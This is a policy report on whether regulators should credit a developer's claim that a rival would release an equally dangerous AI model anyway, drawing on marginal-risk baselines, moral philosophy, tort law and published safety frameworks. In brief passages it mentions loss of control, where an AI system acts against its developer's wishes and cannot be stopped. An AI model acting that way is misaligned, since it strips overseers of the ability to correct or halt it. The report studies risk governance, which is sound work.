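# Weighing the Claim That a Rival Would Release the Same AI Anyway

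## The claim and the decisions it is meant to change

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can do serious harm if misused. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic announced one, Claude Mythos Preview, which could reportedly find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can use such a model to repair software, and attackers can use it to break in. Someone has to decide whether to release the model, to whom and on what conditions.

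A developer that wants to release an AI may argue that stopping the release would prevent little or no harm, because a rival already supplies the same capability or soon will. This report calls that argument the competitor claim. It is worth considering, because if it is true, refusing the release hurts the developer and its honest customers and protects nobody. But a regulator that accepts a false claim allows harm that a refusal would have prevented. Here, "regulator" means any public body that can allow, delay or stop a release, and "applicant" means the developer whose release the regulator is judging, whether or not the law requires a formal application.

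### The premises

Written out, the claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A rival has, or soon will have, a model with the same dangerous capability as the applicant's.
2. The rival has released that model, or will release it, with safeguards no better than the applicant's.
3. People who cannot get the applicant's model will turn to the rival's and get the same help from it.

Therefore a refusal prevents nothing.

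Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model: refusing dangerous requests, monitoring use, restricting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model.

Any one premise can fail while the other two hold. A rival's model may be just as capable but refuse requests that the applicant's model would answer. Or it may answer every request, but the people who would misuse it may never have heard of it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists conditions that must hold for misuse to stay at the same level: bad actors know about the rival's risky model, they can move to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both models together. The brief rates the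 first two conditions as questionable and the last as unlikely, since two models with different strengths may do more in combination than either does alone. These ratings are judgements that were not tested by experiment, but they show that "users will switch" assumes several things that may not be true.

The third premise also covers only people who seek out dangerous help. People don't seek out bad medical advice from a chatbot, and the harm from it grows with the number of users. A second carelessly built product therefore adds to the damage from the first. The same holds for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of such an event, two such models could double the probability. For these harms, the competitor claim fails at its third premise,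 no matter how good the evidence is for the other two.

Developers have already written this reasoning into their own rules, mostly to justify weaker safeguards. Of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025, Williams and colleagues found at least six that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was stricter. It required OpenAI to confirm rigorously that the rival had such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. An argument for release extends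 the same reasoning, since withholding a model is the strictest safeguard a developer has.

### Two versions, and a different argument

The competitor claim comes in two versions, which call for different evidence. One, the availability claim, is that a rival's released model already does the same. Anthropic made a claim of this kind in June 2026, when the US government halted its Claude Fable 5 model. The company replied that other public models could find the same software flaws, in a statement quoted in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). An outsider can check such a claim by running the other models.

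The forecast claim is that a rival will release the same capability within a stated time. Nobody can run a model that does not exist yet, so the evidence has to come from past trends and from what outsiders know of the rival's plans. The lag, meaning the time between one developer reaching or releasing a capability and a rival doing the same, matters here in a way that it does not for the availability claim. If the rival will release the capability in six months, refusing to release it today still prevents any harm it would have caused in those six months. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) left open whether a developer's risk estimates should take account of the systems it expects from competitors, and warned that if they do, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

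A third argument often accompanies these two, and a regulator should keep it separate. This is the argument that a careful developer must stay at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models, to have any influence on how the technology develops. Anthropic gave this as a reason in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, Anthropic wrote, the least careful would set the pace and "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the underlying worry as a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do and one that slows down alone falls behind.

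The competitor claim is that a refusal changes nothing because suppliers are interchangeable, whereas the influence argument is that a refusal makes things much worse because suppliers differ. An applicant can consistently hold both views, since two models may be equally useful to a criminal even if their makers do different amounts of safety research, but evidence for one view does not support the other. The influence argument is also about staying competitive, which a developer can do while holding back a particular model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. To use the argument to support a particular release, the applicant would have to show that its position depends on that release, for example because it needs the revenue.

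In practice people often don't separate the arguments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that the company did not feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (reprinted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). He could have meant that such commitments achieve nothing, or that the company would lose its place by making them. A commenter on the online essay *Marginal risk is BS* distinguished the arguments more clearly, replying that people work at such companies because they believe they improve the odds of a good future, so the essay's attack on marginal risk does not apply to them. The essay's author answered that the essay was criticizing the concept as an institution, and the risk-taking it excuses, whatever individuals' motives.

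Arguments from national rivalry need the same care. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, responded that other countries would not follow American rules if the United States held itself back. His remark appears in a CNBC report republished in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sacks's worry about which country leads may be a good reason to release a model, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how much harm a refusal would prevent.

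### Stages of release and the decisions at stake

Release is a range, and the competitor claim can be true at one point on it and false at another.

The narrowest stage of release is internal use, in which only the developer's own staff run the model. The second is access for selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a few critical infrastructure providers under a programme called Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million to help them secure their systems. Even so, reports emerged within weeks that unauthorised users had gained access, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*. The third stage is public access, in which anyone can use the model through the developer's own service, while the developer keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can switch the model off. A developer may use two stages at once. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access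 to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic opened Fable 5 to all users but kept its sibling, Mythos 5, for the Glasswing partners.

The last stage is open weights, where the developer publishes the trained parameters, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025. Nobody can recall the model after that, so any mistake is permanent, whereas at the third stage the developer can still withdraw access once someone notices a mistake.

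When an applicant points to a rival, the regulator needs to know which stage of release the rival has reached. If the rival has only shown a capability to a few vetted partners, it has not supplied that capability to the public, so its example gives little support to an applicant who wants to offer it to everyone. Similarly, a rival's monitored public service does not show that publishing a model's weights would add nothing.

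The regulator, for its part, has four basic decisions open to it:

- approve the release;
- approve it with conditions, such as stronger safeguards or a narrower stage;
- delay it for a set time;
- halt it, by refusing permission or by ordering the developer to withdraw a model already in use.

These can follow one another. OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June 2026, but at the US government's request it began with a preview for a small group of partners. By 8 July the government had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

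The evidence an applicant needs about a rival depends on which decision the applicant wants to avoid. To avoid an indefinite halt, it may be enough to show that a rival will arrive within the year. That evidence is almost no help against a 30-day delay, because the rival would arrive long after the delay had ended. To avoid a condition, such as monitoring for attempted cyberattacks, the applicant must show that a rival offers the same capability without the monitoring.

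### Who decides now

Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to release a model. Just Security observed that no regulator could have forced Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary review through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and states that it authorises no mandatory licensing. People disagree about how voluntary this is. A White House official told CNBC that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", but one of CNBC's unnamed sources expected that the government would have to approve the partners in future rollouts. The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement licensing in all but name. The administration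 reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models it would cover was unclear. Several groups want a formal power to block models. Just Security proposes that regulators be able to pause a model before deployment, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a business leaders' group has called for authority to halt models that carry catastrophic risk.

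### The basic vocabulary, with an example

An example with invented figures helps define the remaining terms. Suppose an applicant releases a model and criminals use it in 30 successful attacks on hospital computers each year. The model's absolute risk is all 30 attacks a year, without subtracting the attacks that would happen in a comparison case.

Some of the attacks would have happened anyway. To say how many, the regulator must choose a baseline, the state of the world with which it compares the release. The marginal risk is the risk that the release adds to that baseline. If the baseline is a world without modern AI, in which the same criminals would have carried out 10 of the 30 attacks, the marginal risk is 20 attacks a year. If it is a world in which a rival's unguarded model is already on sale, and the criminals would have carried out 28 attacks with that model's help, the marginal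 risk is 2. The applicant's model and the damage done with it are the same in both cases.

Substitution is the degree to which users who are denied one model would get the same help from another. In the example, 20 of the attacks depend on help from AI, and for 18 of those the criminals could have got it from the rival, so substitution is 90%. If the rival's safeguards instead stopped most of those criminals, only 12 of the 30 attacks would succeed without the applicant's model. Substitution would then drop to 10% and the marginal risk would rise from 2 attacks to 18, even though both models are as capable as before. The second premise, about safeguards, therefore matters as much as the first.

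Marginal risk is a respectable idea that long predates this dispute. Regulators of nuclear energy and transport use it, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defends it as a way to keep interventions in proportion to the risk. The report cites early studies on chatbots from 2023, in which people with only internet access found information related to biological weapons at rates similar to people who also had a chatbot. Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence on which to base absolute figures.

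The figures should give the added risk as an amount, because a percentage doesn't show how large the original risk was. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* illustrates this by comparing a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks with a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The figures also need a stated baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that the policies don't consistently specify whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with one that already has the riskiest available models. In the example above, that choice alone changes the figure from 20 attacks to 2.

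### The questions a regulator must answer

A regulator has to settle several questions before the competitor claim can change a decision. They are best taken in this order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Should the claim count at all, or is an applicant answerable for the harm its model does, whatever others do?
2. If it counts, with what state of the world should the regulator compare the release?
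3. Given that baseline, how much harm would a refusal prevent, and for how long?
4. Where the applicant says that a rival's model already does the same, does it, for the same users and with safeguards no better?
5. Where the applicant says that a rival will soon do the same, how good is the evidence for the date?
6. How do regulators in other fields test claims of this kind?
7. What happens to the total risk when every developer makes the claim and each points to the others?
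8. What do current laws and bills allow a regulator to do about it?

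## Whether the claim should count at all

Moral philosophers have long debated the defence that someone else would have done the same harm anyway. A developer that makes the competitor claim offers this defence. If the defence is worthless, a regulator can ignore the claim and need not study rivals.

### The case for counting it

A regulator refuses a release to prevent harm, so a refusal that prevents none has drawbacks and no benefit. This reasoning follows from consequentialism, the view that people should judge a choice by its results. Williams and colleagues grant that the reasoning is intuitively reasonable when developers use it to justify weaker safeguards, but then criticise it.

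Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, has poor health and small children and cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he opposes such research, the chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to someone with no scruples who will push the research along faster. Anyone who counts only results should tell George to accept, because his family gains and the research goes more slowly than it would under the other candidate.

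The same reasoning is clearly right when people are trying to do good. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that floodwater has trapped a hundred miners and that four people can save them by raising a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere on your own, and a fifth person would take your place at the lift. You should save the ten, because the miners will live either way. It would be odd to consider the replacement here but ignore it when the act is harmful.

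An applicant that reasons like this must also apply the reasoning to the benefits. If a rival's model is interchangeable with the applicant's, honest customers can switch to it as easily as criminals can, so they lose little from a refusal. A refusal could hurt honest users a lot while stopping no criminals only if the two models differed in some way that matters only to honest users.

The argument also seems to excuse too much. Glover points out in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003) that someone will always be willing to work as a contract killer or a torturer. Most people would not accept "someone else would have taken the job" as an excuse from either. Yet Glover thought that anyone who judges acts by their results would find the argument very hard to refute. The argument is also stronger for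 an AI release than for a contract killing, because the same model that helps attackers also helps people repair their software.

### A small share of a large harm

People often confuse "my act makes no difference" with "my act makes very little difference". Glover separates them with a story about bandits. A hundred villagers each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred armed bandits each take one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

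Glover answers with a principle of divisibility. When harm is a matter of degree and many small acts add up to it, each act counts as its fraction of the total, even if nobody could detect that fraction alone. Each bandit took a hundredth of each of the hundred lunches, so under this principle each counts as having taken one whole lunch.

The regulator should count the risk a model adds, even when the addition is small. In the hospital example from the previous section, criminals carry out 30 attacks with the applicant's model and would have carried out 28 with the rival's, so the regulator should count the other 2. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's argument of May 2025 that it could lower its safeguards because its own addition to the risk would be small.

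The bandit example does not help with the 28, though. If one bandit stays at home, every villager keeps a bean. Under the competitor claim, another bandit is waiting to take whatever the first one leaves, and divisibility does not rebut that claim.

### Effects the argument leaves out

Glover replies to the weapons scientist that "someone else will do it" covers only one result of the choice. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research instead. Explaining his refusal may also make such work a little less respectable among his colleagues, while accepting the job may make it more respectable. Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. For example, when people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, and then still fewer people buy it.

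A regulator's decisions have side effects of the same kind. A refusal may encourage regulators elsewhere to refuse, and an approval gives the next applicant another released model to cite. These effects are probably larger for a regulator than for an unknown chemist, because other developers watch its decisions. But side effects can be small or favor going ahead. Glover admits that a scientist with little influence and a large family to feed might do best, on balance, to take the job. So a regulator that relies on side effects needs some evidence of them in the case before it.

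Glover rejects the popular shortcut of asking what would happen if everyone did the same, partly because of an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. "What if every developer released dangerous models?" has an alarming answer, but it misdescribes what the developer proposes. The accurate question is "What if every developer released a dangerous model whenever a rival would otherwise release the same one?" Once the question includes every fact that affects the results, it has the same answer as the question about the single release. Leaving those facts out can be dangerous. A country might disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then find that no other country had.

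### Acts that harm together

Parfit raised a different objection, using a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If all that matters is the difference each act makes, neither did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He limited the set to the acts of the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This excludes bystanders and anyone else whose behaviour had nothing to do with the death.

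Suppose two developers have released equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and a criminal uses one of them to attack a hospital. The attack would still have happened if only one developer had withheld its model, but not if both had. By Parfit's reasoning, both did wrong. The case against an applicant that makes a forecast claim is stronger. Its rival has released nothing yet, so for now the smallest group that could prevent the harm is the applicant alone.

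Katz argues, in a related case, that buying goods from a harmful industry contributes causally to the harm even when there are so many buyers that one purchase changes nothing. A shopper can therefore become complicit by buying. Katz concedes that this leaves open the deeper question of whether and why the shopper should avoid being complicit when her contribution is so small.

The usual reply is that judging the two developers together does not settle what either one should do. If the other developer will release its model regardless, holding back saves nobody. Parfit's own miners example supports this reply, because in it he advises the rescuer to take other people's behaviour as given. The joint-harm argument matters most in practice for someone who can change what the whole group does, such as a regulator that can itself stop the rivals.

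### Answering for one's own acts

Bernard Williams thought consequentialists had missed what troubles George. According to Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), he objected that their theory makes people responsible for what others do, and that nobody can think like that and keep their integrity. George has a special responsibility for his own actions. If another man builds the weapons, that is the other man's act, even though George could have slowed the work by taking his place.

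Glover discusses a similar idea as the Solzhenitsyn principle, after a line in the Russian novelist's Nobel lecture: the lie may come into the world, and may even triumph, but not through me. He worries that the principle lets people avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. In another of Bernard Williams's cases, soldiers about to shoot twenty captives offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots the other one. A visitor who refuses for the sake of his integrity has valued it above nineteen lives. The principle also relies on the disputed view that doing harm is worse than knowingly letting the same harm happen. Glover suspects that people accept it because they admire those who live by it, although one can admire a person and still think the decision wrong.

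The principle may be a good reason for an engineer to resign, or for a company to hold back a model it could sell. It is a weaker reason for a regulator, which uses its power on behalf of other people. If an official refuses a release only so that the agency has no part in the harm, and no hospital is safer as a result, other people lose the model's benefits for the sake of the agency's conscience.

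### Harm that would have happened anyway

An applicant might go further and deny that its release does any harm. Under the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms you if you would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition of harm. If it is right, and a rival's model would have led to the same attacks, the applicant's release harmed nobody.

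The definition has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause does damage that another would have done just afterwards. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob is no worse off than he would have been without Alice's theft, so by the definition she did not harm him, though most people would say she did.

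Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, which the analyst has to choose. Here the default is that Alice leaves the clubs alone. The harm is Bob's score under the default minus his actual score, or zero if the result is negative. There are then two ways to do the sum:

- For the total harm, let everything follow from the default, including Eve's theft. Bob scores 0 under the default and 0 in fact, so the harm is 0.
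- For the direct harm, remove Alice's theft but hold Eve to what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob now keeps his clubs and scores 1 under the default, so the harm is 1.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reach the same verdict by asking what actually caused the loss. Under their test, an act is a cause if changing it changes the outcome, and the analyst may hold some other facts as they really were. They apply the test to a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him, and the same steps work for Alice. If we remove Alice's theft but hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft caused his loss. For the loss to count as harm, Bob must also end up below a default level of well-being and below the level he reached in the comparison. The natural default is that people keep what they own,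 which scores 1. Bob's 0 is below both levels, so Alice harmed him.

The same calculations work for the hospitals. The total harm of the release is 30 minus 28, or 2 attacks. To find the direct harm, the analyst holds the rival's contribution at its actual level, which is zero because the criminals used the applicant's model. Criminals would have managed 10 attacks with no modern AI, so the direct harm is 30 minus 10, or 20 attacks. Both numbers are correct, because criminals used the applicant's model to carry out 20 attacks they could not have managed without modern AI, and a refusal would have prevented 2 of them.

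Beckers and colleagues complain that Richens and colleagues give no rule for deciding which causal paths to include, so analysts can tailor the answer. Richens and colleagues reply that the test Beckers and colleagues propose finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The test holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Under either account, an analyst still has to say which comparison matters and why.

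Sometimes the alternative is worse than what happened, and applicants with better safeguards than their rivals will say this is true in their case. Beckers and colleagues consider a self-driving car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely. In their terms, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the swerve was justified. Bob answers that the car could have alerted him, and he could then have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the car did strictly harm him.

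A regulator can usually approve a release with stronger safeguards, and it should consider that option even if the applicant compares its release only with a world where criminals use a more reckless rival's model. If the stronger safeguards would make the release safer, the rival's recklessness does not justify releasing the model as it stands.

### How courts treat several causes

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, faces the same puzzle. Courts normally start with the but-for test, under which a defendant did not cause an injury that would have happened without their conduct. The test works well unless two causes were each enough to produce the injury. Suppose two careless people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the test, neither person caused the loss, because the other's fire would have burned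 the house down anyway.

The legal scholar Richard Wright defended a better test, the NESS test (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), in "Causation in Tort Law" (1985). Under this test, an act is a cause of an injury if it belongs to a set of conditions that really existed and were together enough to produce the injury, but would not have been enough without the act. The first fire, the dry timber and the wind form one such set. They were enough to burn the house without the second fire, but the timber and wind alone were not. So the first fire was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the second.

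Under the test, Alice's theft is a cause because it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to deprive Bob of his clubs. Eve's theft never happened, so it cannot belong to any such set. Likewise, a rival's model that a criminal might have used, but did not, is not a cause of the attack. This doesn't automatically make the applicant liable. The criminal's deliberate act came between the release of the applicant's model and the harm to the hospital, and courts consider separately how such an act affects liability.

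The asbestos cases concern a different difficulty, which is proof. The claimants in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) had breathed asbestos dust in more than one job. Breathing asbestos fibres can cause mesothelioma, a deadly cancer. A single fibre was as likely as many to have triggered the disease, so the claimants could not show which employer had caused it. Under the ordinary test, every employer could have escaped liability by pointing to the others. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, allowed the claims because each employer had breached its duty and materially increased the risk.

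Later decisions clarified the rule. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament overrode that decision the same year, and a victim can now recover the whole sum from any one of those responsible. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court considered whether the rule applied when only one defendant had exposed the victim and the other possible source was asbestos in the general atmosphere. Local Government Lawyer reports that one of the victims had been a pupil at a secondary school that contained asbestos. The court held the local authority liable.

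A developer that points to the dangerous help already available is in a similar position to that authority, and the decision suggests that a court need not accept the excuse. But the rule is a narrow exception. The judgment in *Barker* records that the judges in another case narrowly refused to extend the principle to medical negligence as a whole. The asbestos rule also addresses which of several sources caused the harm, whereas the competitor claim concerns what would have happened if one source had been missing. The analogy would be most useful where investigators know that a criminal had help from an AI model but cannot tell whose.

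### Deciding before the harm

The claim that a rival would release the same AI anyway can be a poor excuse in court and still be good evidence for a regulator. A court decides who must pay for an injury that has already happened, while a regulator has to decide beforehand which choice will leave people safer. If Alice steals Bob's clubs, she owes him compensation even if Eve would have stolen them otherwise. But a guard who knows about Eve and can stop only Alice will not save the clubs by stopping her.

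So a regulator deciding on a release should count the claim as evidence of what a refusal would achieve. The direct harm of 20 attacks and the NESS test are relevant to who would be answerable afterwards, but it would be a mistake to refuse a release on the assumption that this would prevent all 20. Divisibility and side effects are also relevant to the regulator's decision, because both concern its real results. The joint-harm argument applies to the extent that the regulator has power over the group.

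It also follows that approval should not protect a developer from lawsuits. If courts accepted the competitor claim as a defence, two developers could each say that the other would have released the same AI anyway, and the injured hospital would get nothing from either. A developer that expects to pay for 20 attacks also has more reason to improve its safeguards beforehand than one that expects to pay for 2.

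A refusal that would not change the number of attacks may still change who suffers them. Richens and colleagues illustrate the problem with a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both treatments 80% survive, but under the second, one patient in ten dies who would have lived without treatment. Doctors prefer the first, and Richens and colleagues capture this preference by giving harm extra weight. An action's score is its expected benefit minus (1 + λ) times its expected harm, both measured against the default action, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to causing harm.

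Suppose there will be 28 attacks whether or not the regulator approves a model, but approval would shift 6 of them to different hospitals, so that six hospitals gain and six lose. If λ is 0, approval scores 6 − 6 = 0, and the regulator has no reason to prefer either decision. If λ is 0.5, approval scores 6 − 9 = −3, and the regulator should refuse even though refusing would not reduce the total number of attacks.

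That result depends on treating refusal as the default. If approval is the default, refusing counts as shifting the attacks, and refusal scores −3 instead. The law may indicate which default to use. Refusal is the natural default where a developer needs permission to release a model, and approval is where it may release unless someone intervenes. A regulator could also reasonably set λ at zero, reasoning that it owes every hospital the same protection.

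## Choosing what the risk is compared with

A regulator that treats the competitor claim as evidence has to choose a baseline before it can measure the risk. In the hospital example, the applicant's model adds either 20 attacks a year or 2, depending on the baseline, and an applicant will prefer the one that gives 2.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen sort baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Each type covers several possible comparisons.

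### The possible baselines

The strictest comparison is with a world that has no modern AI. It counts all the help that a model gives criminals, including help that another model would have given them. Google DeepMind uses this baseline in a danger threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve developers' policies. Rivals' releases don't lower the measured risk under this baseline, so it is the same for the tenth developer to reach a capability as for the first.

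A fixed past date gives similar results and is easier to define. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses a later date. One of its thresholds covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Anthropic's comparison world includes some help from chatbots and OpenAI's does not. Choosing a later date makes an applicant's model seem to add less risk.

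A developer can also compare a model with its own previous one. Williams and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. This comparison shows what has changed, which helps testers find new dangers. But it favours developers whose previous model was already dangerous, and those that release often, because each step is small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* left open whether a baseline should include the developer's own systems or only its competitors'. If its own systems count, a developer can use one risky release to excuse the next. A regulator that could order the developer to withdraw the earlier model has no reason to accept that excuse.

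An applicant that makes the availability claim is asking for a comparison with the released rival model that would help criminals most. This comparison comes closest to measuring what a refusal would change today, provided that users would switch to the rival. But it favours developers that release later. In the example, the rival released first and added 18 attacks compared with a world without modern AI. The applicant came second with a slightly more dangerous model and has to account for only the 2 further attacks it would add. A developer could therefore benefit from waiting for a reckless rival to release first.

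For the forecast claim, the right comparison is with the rival's expected release. Suppose the rival will release a new model in six months, and criminals will then carry out 30 attacks a year instead of 28. Without the applicant's model, there would be 14 attacks in the first half of the year and 15 in the second, for a total of 29. With it there would be 30, so the applicant's model adds 1. That figure is reliable only if the forecast is. Two developers could even use each other's planned models as baselines before either model exists.

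The table collects the results. All its figures are invented.

| Baseline | Attacks in a year without the applicant's model | Attacks the model adds | Whom the baseline favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10 | 20 | No applicant, since early and late developers get the same treatment |
| Best models of 2023 | 12 | 18 | Nobody in particular, but a later date would help every applicant |
| Applicant's previous model | 25 | 5 | Developers that release often in small steps |
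| Best released rival | 28 | 2 | Developers that follow a reckless rival |
| Rival's release expected in six months | 29 | 1 | Applicants with confident forecasts |

These figures can all be correct because they compare the risk with different baselines. To know what refusing a release would prevent, a regulator needs to compare the risk with a world where the model isn't released but criminals can still use every other model available to them. It needs a different baseline, either a world without AI or the world at a fixed date, to judge how dangerous AI has become or how strong a model's safeguards should be.

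Williams and colleagues also list human performance as a baseline. Meta, for instance, tests its models on professional hacking challenges and compares them with human experts. This comparison shows how capable a model is, but a regulator cannot use it to measure the added harm. A model could fall short of the experts and still help thousands of people who know nothing about hacking.

Whatever the baseline, the regulator must compare both models either before safeguards or after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the traditional distinction between inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, and residual risk, the level that remains after them. If an applicant counts the attacks that criminals could carry out with its own safeguarded model, then subtracts those they could carry out with the rival's model without safeguards, it will understate the risk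 its own model adds.

### The case for measuring marginal risk

The main advantages of marginal risk over absolute risk are that it is easier to measure and that it keeps rules from targeting dangers that are already common.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, consider organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody can say how well either one performs, because the outcomes come too late, are too expensive to determine or never become known. The organisation can still compare the AI system with the existing process.

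Comparison helps because many errors cancel out. Suppose testers give two models the same fifty hacking tasks. The tasks may be much easier than breaking into a real hospital, so neither score shows how many attacks to expect. But if one model solves 30 tasks and the other 28, the regulator learns that the first is about 7% better at these tasks, since they were equally easy for both. The regulator still needs absolute figures, which the laboratory test cannot provide. If criminals carry out 28 attacks a year with the weaker model, 7% more is about 2 extra attacks, but if they carry out 2,800, it is about 200.

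The other advantage is that the comparison helps decide what rules should cover. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Without such a test, a regulator could restrict a chatbot for repeating what any chemistry textbook contains.

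*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends marginal risk mainly for dangers that existed before AI and that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control, marginal and absolute risk are the same because the danger would not exist in a world without AI. In that case, an applicant can lower the marginal figure only by adding other developers' AI to the baseline.

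### A stricter rule from transport

European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As Williams and colleagues describe it, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Under GAMAB, the applicant in the hospital example would fail because 30 attacks are more than 28. It would have to improve its safeguards until criminals could carry out no more than 28 attacks with its model. The regulator could reasonably lower the limit to 12 if another developer sold an equally capable model with safeguards that held attacks to that number, because that model would have the better claim to be the state of the art. An applicant making the competitor claim instead points to the rival with the weakest safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its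 safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Similar reasoning appears in research on dangerous viruses. If several laboratories already work with a virus, regulators may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, whereas work on a new pathogen is harder to accept. But those laboratories operate under strict supervision, unlike AI developers.

GAMAB works best when a new system replaces an old one. If a new train replaces an equally safe old train, the number of accidents stays the same. A new AI model is usually added to the models already in use. Where harm grows with the number of users, as with bad medical advice, a model as safe as its rival can still increase the total harm.

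### What developers have written into their own rules

Several developers use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and another to decide how well to protect it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both define their thresholds for biological weapons relative to a world with little or no modern AI, but they allow themselves to consider rivals when they set safeguards.

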